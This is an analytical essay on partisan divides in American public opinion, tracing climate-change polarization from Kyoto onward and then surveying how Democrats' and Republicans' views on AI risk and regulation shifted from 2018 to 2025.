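In December 1997, negotiators in Kyoto agreed on a treaty that set mandatory limits on industrial countries' greenhouse gas emissions. President Bill Clinton and Vice President Al Gore had spent the autumn calling for action on warming, while many prominent Republicans expressed doubt. The treaty had little support in either party. In July the Senate had voted 95 to 0 against signing any agreement that exempted developing countries or would seriously harm the American economy.

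Resources' *American Opinion on Global Warming* reports two national surveys commissioned by Jon Krosnick, Penny Visser and Allyson Holbrook, one of 688 adults just before the autumn debate and another of 725 just after it. The share of the public who thought the world had been warming hardly changed, from 77% to 79%. But it rose from 72% to 86% among strong Democrats and only from 68% to 69% among strong Republicans, so the gap between them grew from 4 points to 17. The gap grew almost entirely among people who said they knew little or nothing about the subject.

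These groups were small. If strong partisans of each party made up about a sixth of each sample, or 120 people, the 13-point growth has a margin of error of about 15 points, so chance alone could account for it. The gap also grew on other questions, such as whether the government should limit air pollution by businesses (from 4 points to 13), but the same people answered those questions. Gallup's 11-point gap in 2001 makes it more likely that the split did begin around Kyoto. The finding about poorly informed people is based on even fewer interviews, so it deserves less weight.

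### Ten years of fights in Congress

The Kyoto treaty never took effect in the United States. According to The Week's *Americans are more polarized over climate change than abortion, polls suggest*, President George W. Bush withdrew the country four years after it was agreed. In 2002 the Republican pollster Frank Luntz wrote a memo advising candidates to stress scientific uncertainty and to say "climate change", which he thought less frightening than "global warming". Guber describes such advice as a way of opposing climate policy without unduly offending voters. Republican leaders would hardly have needed it if their voters had already been as hostile to climate policy as the leaders were.

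Some Republicans wanted emissions limits. In 2003 John McCain, a Republican senator from Arizona, and Joe Lieberman, a Democrat from Connecticut, proposed an emissions trading system, in which the government caps total emissions and companies buy and sell permits to emit. The Senate rejected the bill by 55 votes to 43, and a revised version by 60 to 38 in 2005. When McCain was the Republican nominee for president in 2008, his position on climate was nearly identical to Barack Obama's, according to The Society Pages' *Are Warming Temperatures a Scientific Consensus or Hoax?* (2016).

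In spring 2008, Dunlap wondered whether Republican voters would follow their nominee, John McCain, on climate change. Instead, in McCright and Dunlap's figures, the share of Republicans who said warming had begun fell from 42% in March 2008 to 32% in March 2009. Voters evidently do not adopt every position their party's leader takes, particularly when many of the party's other politicians and commentators disagree with him, as they did with McCain.

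Most of the drop came before the fight over emissions trading under Obama. The House did not pass its emissions trading bill until June 2009, by 219 votes to 212, with eight Republicans in favour. The Democratic share also fell by 8 points in the year to March 2009, so part of the cause was probably something that affected everyone, such as the financial crisis. The gap between the parties grew by about 4 points during the following year, which included the House vote.

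The fight seems to have changed Republican politicians more than it changed Republican voters. Charles and David Koch, billionaire brothers whose company refined oil, backed Americans for Prosperity, an advocacy group that asked politicians to pledge opposition to any climate law that raised government revenue. A Republican who refused could expect trouble from donors and perhaps a rival in the next primary. The Senate never voted on the House bill, and by the 2010 election, according to McCright and Dunlap, scepticism about climate change had become a litmus test for Republican candidates.

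Insurance Journal's *Americans Doubt Countries Will Do Enough to Tame Climate Change* (2026) reports that 87% of Democrats and 31% of Republicans told Pew in March 2026 that they supported more federal climate policy. The gap has never been below 51 points in the decade that Pew has asked about this, though the White House has changed party three times. Democrats and Republicans have also moved apart on the cause of warming. In 2001, 72% of Democrats and 52% of Republicans told Gallup that human pollution was mainly responsible. In 2026, the figures were 90% and 28%.

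### What could explain the timing

McCright and Dunlap used ten annual Gallup polls from 2001 to 2010, each of 1,000 to 1,060 adults, to test whether the growing gap was really about party. Their model has the form

log-odds of saying warming has begun = a + bP + ct + dPt + other traits

where P runs from 1 for a Republican to 5 for a Democrat and t counts the years. If d is positive, the parties are moving apart. They estimated it at 0.037, which comes to 0.037 × 4 × 9 ≈ 1.33 over the full range of party and nine years. The odds that a Democrat would give this answer, relative to the odds for a Republican, therefore grew about 3.8 times (e^1.33), with ideology, education, income, churchgoing and several other traits held constant.

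Across the decade, the gap between the parties was also wider among college graduates (34 points) than among everyone else (19 points), and wider among people who said they understood global warming very well (42 points) than among the rest (18 points). Kahan's survey of science knowledge found a similar pattern, but elite-cue theory predicts it too, so the pattern does not help to choose between Kahan's explanation and elite-cue theory. Because the polls surveyed different people each year, they also cannot show whether Republicans changed their minds or people worried about the climate left the party.

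In *Shifting public opinion on climate change*, Brulle, Carmichael and Jenkins investigated what changed overall public concern about climate change. They combined 74 surveys with 84,086 respondents into a quarterly index covering 2002 to 2010. According to Ohio State University's summary, *Political leaders play key role in how worried Americans are* (2012), the index roughly matches the percentage of Americans who saw climate change as a serious threat. It stayed between 41 and 45 until 2005, peaked at about 53 in 2007, when McCain and other prominent Republicans were working with Democrats on legislation, and fell below 45 by the end of 2008.

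The researchers compared these movements with extreme weather, scientific publications, media coverage, campaigning by advocacy groups, the economy, and signals from party leaders, which they measured by press statements, votes and hearings in Congress. Party leaders had the largest effect and the economy came second. Media coverage mattered, but it mostly reflected what politicians and advocates were saying. Droughts, floods, hurricanes, heat waves and routine scientific papers had no effect, while major reports had a small one. Brulle and Jenkins add in *Partisan Battles and Shifting Public Opinion on Climate Change* (2012) that Gore's documentary *An Inconvenient Truth*, released in 2006, raised concern strongly but briefly.

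Nine years of quarterly data provide only 36 readings, and several of the possible causes changed at the same time. In 2008, for instance, unemployment rose as Republicans in Congress voted against environmental bills more often. A correlation over time also cannot rule out that politicians were following their voters. Even when politicians made their statements first, they may have anticipated how voters' views would change. Because the index is an average, it cannot show whether the parties were moving apart in their views.

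Merkley and Stecula (2020), in *Party Cues in the News*, looked at the parties separately. They measured scepticism about climate change with nearly 200 polls, quarterly for 2001 to 2014 and annually for 1986 to 2014, and used software to count climate messages in the news. Republican scepticism rose after Democratic politicians featured more in the coverage. They argue that Republicans were probably reacting against people they disliked. In their experiment with 3,000 Americans recruited through Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, Republicans became more sceptical after reading that Democratic politicians endorsed climate science.

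The Breakthrough Institute essay *Unbalanced* challenges the view that industry misled the public through the press. People who denied climate change appeared in at most a quarter of news articles on the subject between 1984 and 2014. Under Bush, fewer than 20% of Republican messages in the news cast doubt on the science. Gore appeared in more than half of Fox News stories about climate change in 2007. A Republican viewer could therefore learn that climate action was a Democratic cause without hearing any Republican reject it.

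The experiment is better evidence of cause than the news counts are, but it can't show how much of the national gap came from such reactions. Gallup's question shows little sign of a Republican backlash when Gore was most prominent. In March 2006, shortly before his film came out, 45% of Republicans said warming had begun, and 46% said so a year later. The share of Republicans who thought the news exaggerated the problem did rise, from 34% in 1997 to 59% in 2008. The gap between the parties on Gallup's question has grown by 55 points since 1997, but 36 of those points come from changes in Democrats' answers, which Republican dislike of Democrats cannot explain.

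Industry money and Democratic advocacy probably affected different people. Merkley and Stecula accept that the industry campaign may have had an important influence on Republican officeholders, even if few voters heard its arguments directly. Those officeholders then gave their voters no strong reason to believe Gore. Counts of news stories can also miss some of what conservatives heard. Dunlap notes that Rush Limbaugh, a radio host with a large conservative audience, was attacking the evidence for warming in the 1990s.

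*Elite Domination of Public Doubts About Climate Change (Not Evolution)* (Tesler, 2017) compares two subjects on which many American conservatives reject the scientific consensus. The amount of political news conservatives took in was perhaps the strongest predictor of their doubts about climate change, but it was unrelated to their views of evolution. If following the news made conservatives distrust scientists in general, it should have affected both.

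### Whether other countries divided

The science of climate change does not seem enough to divide people by party, because it has not done so in every country. Guber cites research that found the Republicans to be an "anomaly" compared with conservative parties abroad. In 2008, while American parties were moving apart, Britain's House of Commons passed the Climate Change Act, which set legally binding emissions targets, by 463 votes to 3. The opposition Conservatives voted for it. Tesler, using differences between countries, changes over time and an experiment, also found that public doubt about warming depended heavily on how common ideological messages about it were.

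The American division was therefore not inevitable, though other countries have divided over climate policy too. Australia, a major coal exporter, introduced a price on carbon in 2012, and a conservative government that had campaigned against it repealed it two years later. British agreement has also weakened. In October 2025 the Conservative leader, Kemi Badenoch, promised to repeal the Climate Change Act. British voters may also have been more divided than the politicians who voted for the Act by 463 to 3. The comparison with Britain is strongest as evidence against the idea that conservatives' values make them reject climate science, since British Conservatives shared many of American conservatives' views about markets and regulation and still voted for binding targets.

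## 2018 to 2024: Republicans were the more worried party

In 2018 neither American party had a position on AI that an ordinary voter could have named. Surveys from the next few years therefore show what Democrats and Republicans thought with very little guidance from their leaders. Republicans were somewhat warier of AI. By September 2026 this had reversed, and AP-NORC found Democrats 22 points more likely than Republicans to say AI was developing too fast.

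### The first detailed survey

The political scientists Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe designed one of the earliest detailed surveys of American attitudes to AI. In June 2018 YouGov interviewed 2,387 adults and narrowed them to a sample of 2,000 that resembled the population. Respondents read a definition of AI and five examples of its use, chosen at random from a list of 14 that included translation and diagnosing disease. After reading these, 41% supported developing AI and 22% opposed it, according to the Center for the Governance of AI's *General attitudes toward AI*. Most of the rest were neutral.

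Zhang and Dafoe put the answers on a scale with a standard deviation of 1 and estimated each trait's effect on support, holding the others constant. Democrats scored 0.20 higher than Republicans, with a margin of error of 0.12. A difference of that size between two groups of equal size accounts for about 1% of the variation in answers. Programming experience made a larger difference, 0.30, while having a degree, being a man and having no religion each made nearly as much difference as party.

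Axios' *America is split over advancing artificial intelligence* (2019) summed up the results by saying that people who opposed AI were the least likely to help design it and the most likely to suffer from it. Zhang and Dafoe made a similar suggestion, noting that women, poorer people and the less educated tend to hold jobs that are easier to automate. This may well explain the divisions by income and education, but the party difference remained after the researchers controlled for both.

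The incumbency effect, the tendency to worry less when one's own party holds the presidency, does not easily explain the difference either. Donald Trump was president in June 2018, so the effect should have made Republicans the less worried party, although few people at the time would have connected AI with the president.

The parties were closer on the kind of AI that might be most dangerous. Zhang and Dafoe asked about machines that could do almost every economically relevant task better than a typical person. Democrats scored 0.11 higher than Republicans on support for developing them, but the margin of error was 0.14, so there may have been no difference. In the whole sample, 34% expected such machines to do more harm than good, including 12% who expected an extremely bad outcome, possibly human extinction.

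### Whether conservatism explains the wariness

Some psychologists think conservatives are more sensitive to threat and uncertainty than liberals are, which could explain why Republicans saw more danger in an unfamiliar technology like AI. Castelo and Ward (2021) tested this idea in five online studies in *Conservatism predicts aversion to consequential Artificial Intelligence*.

For the first study, the researchers recruited 400 people through Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. Participants read about AI's potential benefits and dangers, including the possibility that it would develop its own goals and hurt people. They then rated how risky AI seemed and how comfortable they would be relying on it. Socially conservative people were less comfortable with AI that diagnosed diseases or drove cars, but conservatism alone explained only 1% of the variation in comfort with diagnosis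 and 4% with driverless cars.

When Castelo and Ward took perceived risk into account, the link between conservatism and discomfort almost disappeared. They read this as a sign that conservatives dislike AI because they think it is risky. But thinking a driverless car is risky and feeling uncomfortable about relying on one are nearly the same attitude, so we would expect either to account for the other. Castelo and Ward also note that their data are correlational and can't establish causation.

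The next two studies are more informative because they compare high-stakes and low-stakes uses of AI. In one, 417 people said how far they would trust AI with each of 27 tasks. Conservatives were less trusting of AI for consequential tasks such as diagnosing disease and hiring staff, but no less trusting of it for recommending music or judging jokes. The relationship for consequential tasks was tiny (standardized coefficient −0.04). It was larger in the other study, in which 502 people considered either a driverless car or a music recommender. Conservatism predicted how risky the car seemed (0.27) but was not detectably related to how risky the music recommender seemed (0.04). This pattern fits a concern about danger better than a general dislike of new technology.

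Castelo and Ward then tried to change conservatives' minds with moral reframing, which means arguing for something in terms of values the audience already holds. Earlier research had suggested that conservatives respond to appeals to purity and loyalty, and liberals to appeals to fairness and care. In the fourth study, 400 people read a case for AI in health care. Some read that it would reduce the number of diseased and infected people, an appeal to purity, and others read that it would give people fairer access to treatment. Conservatives' support was about the same after the purity argument (6.76) as after the fairness argument (6.51), but liberals' support was lower after the purity argument (7.07 against 7.90). The reframing narrowed the gap between the two groups only by reducing liberals' support.

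In a final test, run only on conservatives, the conservative version also appealed to tradition and patriotism. Average support was 6.23 with one version and 6.26 with the other. A short text from an unknown author may be too weak to change anyone's views. Neither version included a conservative leader's opinion of AI, the kind of information that did change Republicans' views in Barber and Pope's experiment with Trump's statements.

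A larger survey suggests that the psychological explanation is incomplete. *What governs attitudes toward artificial intelligence adoption and governance?* (O'Shaughnessy, Schiff and colleagues, 2022) reports a May 2021 survey of 3,524 American adults from a commercial panel that set quotas for age, gender, race and region. The survey measured individualism and egalitarianism with questions adapted from Kahan's, along with general aversion to risk and distrust of technology.

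Conservatives in this survey were less supportive of AI overall, but they were more supportive than liberals of using it to predict crime and control weapons. Their view seems to have depended partly on who would use the AI, and against whom. A general sensitivity to danger is a less likely explanation, since it would hardly make people favor autonomous weapons. It would probably also make risk-averse people less supportive of AI, yet people who were averse to risk in everyday life were slightly more supportive than others, once the analysis had separated their caution from distrust of technology.

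The results also only partly fit Kahan's theory. Individualists were more favourable to AI, as the theory predicts for a product of commerce and industry. But egalitarians were more favourable too, although they usually distrust new technologies. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues suggest that the public may have thought automated systems would be fairer than the people in charge. So in 2021 egalitarians did not yet see AI mainly as something big business was doing to everyone else, a view that would make them fear it under Kahan's theory.

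Values did seem to matter a good deal. The researchers' full model explained 27% of the variation in whether people expected to benefit from AI personally, compared with 13% for a version that gave values no direct influence. Some of this improvement is less impressive than it sounds, because the scale for distrust of technology asked about things like discomfort with new technologies. People who reported that discomfort were likely to be uncomfortable about AI too, so the scale describes their attitude more than it explains it.

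### Pew's question about concern and excitement

None of these surveys repeated its questions, so they cannot show whether the parties' views were growing closer or further apart. The best series for that comes from the Pew Research Center. Pew first defined AI as programs that learn tasks people typically do, such as recognizing speech. It then asked how "the increased use of artificial intelligence computer programs in daily life" made people feel, according to Strategic Finance's *The Gradual Acceptance of AI*. Respondents could say they were more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both.

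Pew's figures are weak evidence about belief in catastrophe. The question asks respondents to weigh excitement against concern, so someone who loses interest in AI without finding it any more dangerous might move from "equally" to "more concerned". It also refers to daily life, and respondents seem to have taken it that way. In November 2021 the more concerned gave reasons such as lost jobs, surveillance and a lack of human connection, according to NPR's *Here's how Americans view facial recognition and driverless cars* (2022).

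In that first survey, of 10,260 adults, 37% were more concerned than excited. *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (Anderson and Bishop, 2025) puts the Democratic share at 31%, counting independents who lean towards the party. The national figure is usually close to the average of the two parties' figures, so the Republican share was probably about 43% or a little higher.

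OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, and millions of people were trying it when Pew repeated its question in December. The answers had hardly changed. Campus Technology's *Pew Research* (2023) reports that 38% were more concerned than excited, one point higher than the year before. TechNewsLit (2023) reports that only 15% were more excited than concerned.

The jump came over the following months. By the start of August 2023, 52% of 11,201 adults surveyed were more concerned than excited about AI. The figure was 46% among Democrats and, as Mahoning Matters reports, 59% among Republicans. The party gap was −13 points, negative because Republicans were more concerned. Even if weighting halved the effective sample size, the margin of error on the gap would be only about 3 points.

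Concern had risen by 15 points among Democrats in under two years, and by about as much among Republicans. So the arrival of chatbots made the public much more worried without dividing it by party. In 2023, party accounted for less than 2% of the variation in answers. The national figure then stayed about the same, at 51% in 2024 according to the Pew Research Center (2025), and by June 2025 the difference between the parties had disappeared.

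Joe Biden was president during all the readings from 2021 to 2024, so the incumbency effect may have added to Republican worry in those years, though it does not explain the 2018 result. Another plausible cause is resentment of technology companies, since Facebook and Twitter had suspended Trump's accounts in January 2021. Republicans who thought Silicon Valley was hostile to conservatives had a reason to dislike the AI it was building. Pew's question cannot separate these causes because it did not cover whom people expected to control AI.

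### Warnings without a party label

The most prominent warnings of 2023 came from scientists and company executives. In March, several thousand people, including Elon Musk and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, signed an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause the training of their most powerful systems for six months. In May, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published a one-sentence statement ranking the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Its signatories included Bengio, his fellow AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

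Voters could not tell from a list like this which side their own party was on. Zaller's theory predicts that in that case Democrats and Republicans who follow the news will move in the same direction, and Pew's figures for that summer fit the prediction. So does a YouGov poll commissioned by the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group that favours tighter control of AI. According to *Poll*, a short report by the Miami radio station WIOD, 75% of Democrats and 78% of Republicans believed that AI could someday threaten the existence of the human race.

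The 3-point difference is too small to mean much, because with 400 voters from each party its margin of error would be about 6 points even before weighting. The high totals also need some caution, because people who agree that AI "could someday" pose a threat may expect disaster within ten years or merely decline to rule it out. When Zhang and Dafoe offered a full range of outcomes in 2018, only 12% chose the worst one, though their question was too different for the two figures to show a trend.

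The poll is better evidence of how the parties compared than of how worried people were. Its question was easy to agree with, but if belief in catastrophe had already been concentrated in one party, the answers should still have differed by party.

### The first signals from party leaders

The clearest early signal came on 30 October 2023, when Biden signed an executive order on AI. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) describes the order as setting new standards for safety and security and including protections for citizens and workers. Companies training the most powerful models had to report their safety test results to the government. The order also required federal agencies to guard against discrimination by AI systems, which brought it closer to an issue the parties already disagreed on.

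Within weeks, Trump promised to cancel the order. Republicans repeated the promise in their July 2024 platform, complaining that the order held back innovation and imposed radical left-wing ideas on the technology. From then on, the two parties openly disagreed about federal AI policy. But the platform opposed Biden's rules without denying that AI was dangerous. Trump had called AI perhaps the most dangerous thing out there in a television interview that February.

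Prominent Democrats were giving mixed signals as well. In California, the Democratic state senator Scott Wiener wrote SB 1047, a bill that would have made developers of the most expensive models prepare safety plans and would have let the state sue them over catastrophic harm. The Democratic majority in the legislature passed it. Nancy Pelosi, the former House speaker, opposed it, as did OpenAI and several large technology companies. The Democratic governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed it in September 2024.

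In July 2024, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, whose venture capital firm had lobbied against SB 1047, announced their support for Trump, citing the Biden administration's policies on AI and cryptocurrency among their reasons. Andreessen is a well-known accelerationist, someone who wants AI developed faster and with few restrictions. Musk endorsed Trump the same month, but he had warned for years that AI might destroy humanity, and in August he supported SB 1047. Trump's new allies therefore gave his voters conflicting messages about how dangerous AI was, even if most of those allies wanted fewer federal rules.

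Jones (2024), *Support for AI Development*, provides some evidence of when ordinary Republicans and Democrats changed places. Since April 2024, Jones has asked 11 Americans a day whether they support further AI development. Republicans' average support overtook Democrats' in December 2024, the month after Trump won the election. That was five months after the platform and more than a year after Biden's order. The timing suggests that the coming change of government mattered more than a written promise few voters would have read.

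The date is approximate. Eleven respondents a day is about 330 a month, and splitting them by party leaves groups so small that chance could shift the crossing point by several months. The respondents also came from a paid online panel, which probably over-represents people who are comfortable with technology.

### Support for regulation pointed to the other party

Republicans were more worried about AI than Democrats in these years, but Democrats were keener on regulating it. The table's figures for how much of the variation party explains are calculated as if the parties were equal in size.

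| Answer | Democrats | Republicans | Gap | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life, 2023 (Anderson and Bishop) | 46% | 59% | −13 | 2% |
| AI could someday threaten human existence, 2023 (WIOD) | 75% | 78% | −3 | 0.1% |
| Government should regulate AI: local officials, 2022 (Hatz and colleagues) | 75% | 43% | 32 | 11% |
| Government should regulate AI: local officials, 2023 (Hatz and colleagues) | 84% | 68% | 16 | 4% |

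The last two rows come from random samples of elected officials in counties, towns and townships, with 524 responses in spring 2022 and 504 a year later. Officials follow politics more closely than most people and know their party's general attitude to regulation, so the gap among voters was probably smaller. But the public showed the same tendency in a Pew survey from summer 2023. According to Governing, 39% of Republicans and a quarter of Democrats thought government regulation of AI would go too far, while 67% of all respondents worried that rules for generative AI would not go far enough.

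Hatz and colleagues could compare worry and policy preferences in the same people. Officials from the two parties had similar expectations about most possible effects of AI, such as surveillance, misinformation and lost jobs. Where their expectations differed, Republicans were more pessimistic. They were less likely to think AI would improve people's health or quality of life. Yet they were also less supportive of regulating AI in general, requiring AI systems to be safe, and checking hiring software for bias. The party gap on general regulation was about twice the gap on whether AI would improve health. Stricter data privacy rules were an exception, with 80% support overall and no significant difference between the parties.

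O'Shaughnessy and colleagues had found this combination among the public in 2021. Conservatives expected less benefit from AI and were less willing to see it used, but also less willing to have the government regulate it. These views are compatible, since a person can think a technology is harmful and also think that federal officials would make matters worse, perhaps by favouring large companies or using the rules against conservatives.

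Republican officials' support for regulation rose from 43% to 68%, the largest change in the survey. Hatz and colleagues think the release of ChatGPT is a likely cause, though they cannot rule out others. They finished their second wave in June 2023, four months before Biden's order, so the officials were not reacting to it. Over the same year, the share of all officials who expected AI to have a negative overall effect in the long run rose from 35% to 55%.

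It is less certain that the parties were really converging. The gap fell by 16 points, with a margin of error of about 11 points based on a simple calculation from the number of officials in each party. But Hatz and colleagues found no significant difference between the parties' trends in a test that used the full five-point scale and adjusted for the large number of comparisons. Democrats also had less room to rise because they started at 75%. And each wave surveyed different officials, so some of the change may reflect who chose to answer.

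At the end of 2024, a Republican politician could have appealed to the party's voters on AI by addressing either their worry about the technology or their dislike of government rules. The party had taken the second approach in its platform.

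## 2025: the party gap closed under a president who favoured AI

Donald Trump returned to the presidency on 20 January 2025 and revoked Biden's AI order the same day, according to the legal alert *President Trump Revokes Biden Administration's AI EO* (2025). On 9–15 June, Pew surveyed 5,023 American adults and again asked whether AI in daily life made them more concerned or more excited. Anderson and Bishop report that 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats were more concerned than excited.

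Since 2023 the Republican share had fallen by 9 points and the Democratic share had risen by 5, which took the party gap from −13 to +1. This shift was barely visible in the national figure, which fell only from 52% to 50%.

Chance is unlikely to explain these changes. If the June sample included about 2,300 people from each party and weighting halved the effective sample size, the margin of error is about 3.5 points for the change in either party's share and about 5 points for the 14-point change in the gap. The rise among Democrats is the least certain change.

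Only about one in ten people in each party were more excited than concerned about AI, so most of the Republicans who were no longer mainly concerned were probably equally concerned and excited.

### Equal worry, divided trust

In late March, Pew had asked 3,605 adults how much they trusted various governments to regulate AI effectively. Anderson and Bishop report that Republicans were more likely than Democrats to trust the United States (54% to 36%), while Democrats were more likely than Republicans to trust the European Union (54% to 33%). Majorities of both parties distrusted China.

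Answers like these probably depend more on how people feel about a government than on what they know of its AI policy. Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025) reports answers to the same question from 25 countries. Few Australians or Turks are likely to have studied American AI rules, yet trust in the United States to regulate AI differed widely within both countries. In Australia, 53% of people on the right trusted it to do so, compared with 15% on the left. In Turkey, 57% of people who liked the United States trusted it, compared with 12% of those who did not.

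Republicans and Democrats can therefore be equally worried about AI and still disagree about what to do. A worried Republican might be content to leave the problem to the Trump administration, while a worried Democrat might see the administration as part of the problem and look to the states or the courts. If worry and trust were unrelated, about 27 of every 100 Republicans and 18 of every 100 Democrats would both worry about AI and trust the federal government to regulate it. The real numbers are probably lower, because in most of the countries Pew surveyed, people who were mainly excited about AI trusted regulators more than worried people did.

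Pew asked about trust only two months after Trump took office, and a single survey can't show whether Democrats would have been the more trusting party under Biden. The answers about the European Union suggest that the president's party is not the whole explanation, since the US president does not control EU policy. Views on regulation may also matter, because the EU passed a broad AI law in 2024 and Democrats generally like regulation more than Republicans do.

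### What the administration told its voters

Three days after taking office, Trump signed another order making it federal policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025) also required officials to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order and to write an action plan within 180 days.

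The White House released the plan on 23 July. The plan's official web page, *AI Action Plan*, describes a race for global dominance and promises a "Golden Age" of innovation. IPWatchdog's *Trump AI Plan Would Penalize States with Regulations Deemed Burdensome* (2025) quotes a passage against giving federal AI money to states with burdensome AI rules. On the same day, Trump signed an order against "woke AI" in the federal government. The order gave Republicans a reason to distrust some AI systems, but that reason was political bias, which was already a Republican complaint.

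The July announcements came too late to explain Pew's June figures. Republicans could have known by June that their president favoured AI, but many may not have. In Jones's daily poll, the parties seem to have changed places around December 2024, before Trump returned to office. Pew's 2023 and 2025 figures are 22 months apart, so they cannot date the change more precisely.

### Ninety-nine votes to one

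The year's biggest political fight over AI was about preemption, a federal law or order that stops states from making their own AI rules. In May, House Republicans passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws as part of Trump's tax and spending bill. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican congresswoman from Georgia, said afterwards she had voted for the bill without knowing it contained the moratorium (The Dispatch, *GOP Lawmakers Wage Tug-of-War Over AI Regulation*).

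The Senate's narrower version would have restricted only states that wanted money from a new $500 million fund for AI infrastructure, according to Insurance Journal (2025). Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, argued that it also put $42 billion of broadband funding at risk. Seventeen Republican governors and 40 state attorneys general opposed the moratorium, as did organizations from the conservative Heritage Foundation to the liberal Center for American Progress, according to the Senate Commerce Committee Democrats' statement *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*.

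Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, the moratorium's main sponsor in the Senate, tried to save it by agreeing a compromise with Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee. The compromise would have cut the ban to five years and let states protect children online and artists' voices, as long as this did not burden AI too much. Cruz said Trump called it "a terrific agreement", according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Blackburn abandoned the compromise within a day and joined Cantwell in proposing to remove the moratorium. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it on 1 July.

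Senators were less united than the vote suggests. Cruz voted to remove the moratorium, then told reporters that it would "absolutely" come back. Republicans held 53 seats and nearly all of the 47 Democrats opposed the provision, so The Texas Tribune (2025) calculated that a handful of Republican defections would be enough to defeat it. Bloomberg Government's *AI Titans Flex Clout to Leverage Tax Bill to Override State Laws* had found at least four Republican senators with reservations. Once enough defections were certain, other Republicans had little reason to go on record supporting a provision that would fail. The vote is good evidence of a revolt by a small group that no one could safely ignore, but it does not show that 99 senators wanted states to regulate AI.

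The administration tried again in November. Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, considered adding preemption to the annual defence bill, and Trump publicly told Congress to "put it in the NDAA, or pass a separate Bill". Congress did neither. Axios' *What Trump could do next on state AI laws* (2025) called this the White House's second major defeat of the year on AI policy.

On 11 December Trump acted alone, by executive order. *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025) set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some broadband money from states with "onerous" AI laws. It also directed officials to draft a national law that would override state rules, except those on child safety. An executive order is much weaker than a statute, but this one made the president's position clear.

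### Republicans against Republicans

The preemption fight exposed a division between the party's populists and its allies in the technology industry. In *How MAGA learned to love AI safety*, Woolf counts Greene and the broadcasters Steve Bannon and Tucker Carlson among the populists. On the other side he puts Cruz, Elon Musk, the investors Marc Andreessen and Peter Thiel, and David Sacks, who advised the White House on AI.

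The industry's allies made two main arguments. NBC News' *From Steve Bannon to Elizabeth Warren, bipartisan backlash erupts* reports that Andreessen called a patchwork of 50 state laws a "startup killer". Thom Tillis of North Carolina, the only senator to vote for keeping the moratorium, argued that state rules would slow America down while China accelerated, and Vice President JD Vance warned that China would not stop if America paused. But Vance was uneasy about AI companionship, which he thought could be "profoundly dark and negative".

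Much of the populists' case was about who would profit from AI. Mike Davis, a conservative activist, told Bannon's audience that the moratorium was an "AI amnesty" for "trillion-dollar Big Tech monopolists" (AP, *How a GOP Rift Over Tech Regulation Doomed a Ban*, 2025). Many of these conservatives already distrusted the technology companies, which they accused of suppressing speech during the pandemic and around elections. Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri warned in a September speech that AI would entrench the power of the already powerful and could put millions out of work (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, *Senator Hawley Warns 'AI Threatens the Working Man' at NatCon5*, 2025). He also wanted strict standards to protect children from chatbots.

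Few Republicans who opposed preemption argued that AI might escape human control. Greene came close when she wrote that "we have no idea what AI will be capable of" in ten years, and Bannon signed a cross-party statement in October against building superintelligence. But Ron DeSantis, the governor of Florida, objected that preemption took away states' sovereignty, and the 17 governors who wrote against the moratorium endorsed Trump's vision of "American AI dominance" in the same letter. Angela Paxton, a Texas state senator who campaigned against the moratorium, told Woolf that she wanted her state to keep its light-touch approach. A Republican could oppose preemption for reasons like these without thinking AI especially dangerous.

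Joe Allen, a writer who appears on Bannon's show, gave Woolf an explanation close to elite-cue theory. He said that people look to politicians for "social proof", and that Trump was signalling that the technology companies were the good guys while Blackburn, Greene and the Democratic senator Richard Blumenthal were signalling the opposite. If so, Republicans who followed politics closely in 2025 heard conflicting cues from their own side, which should have slowed sorting. But Trump's cues were stronger, because he reaches far more Republicans than Blackburn does and Greene fell out with him that autumn.

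Trump's position also became clearer over the year. Davis said he had texted the president in the summer, advising him to stay neutral. After the Senate vote, the White House said only that Trump fully supported the bill as passed. In November, Trump publicly demanded preemption. Pew ran its survey in June, so it cannot show whether Republican voters followed him.

### Other polls from 2025

Most other polls also found small differences between the parties. In the University of Massachusetts poll from April, majorities of both parties wanted strict regulation, though the shares differed by 12 points, and 29% of each party expected AI to make them more productive, according to the Cobb County Courier. *Americans on Regulating Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, from the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation, found that majorities of both parties supported every proposal it tested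 in July, including rules for deepfakes and for AI systems that make decisions about health care or banking.

A poll by EPIC, the University of Chicago's energy policy institute, found that 72% of Americans were at least somewhat concerned about AI's effect on the environment. Democrats were 13 points more concerned than Republicans, the smallest party gap for any high-emission industry in the poll. The parties were already far apart on the environment, and people who knew little about data centres could still answer from their general views about pollution, which may explain why the gap was larger than on most questions about AI itself.

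The table compares some of the year's figures. Gallup asked whether the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if this slowed development.

| Answer | Democrats | Republicans | Gap | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life (Anderson and Bishop) | 51% | 50% | 1 | 0% |
| Trust the US to regulate AI (Anderson and Bishop) | 36% | 54% | −18 | 3% |
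| Trust the EU to regulate AI (Anderson and Bishop) | 54% | 33% | 21 | 4% |
| Keep safety rules even if AI develops more slowly (Gallup) | 88% | 79% | 9 | 1% |
| AI will do the environment more harm than good (EPIC) | 37% | 28% | 9 | 1% |
| AI is among the likeliest causes of human extinction (YouGov) | 12% | 18% | −6 | 1% |
| Climate change is among the likeliest causes of human extinction (YouGov) | 56% | 12% | 44 | 22% |

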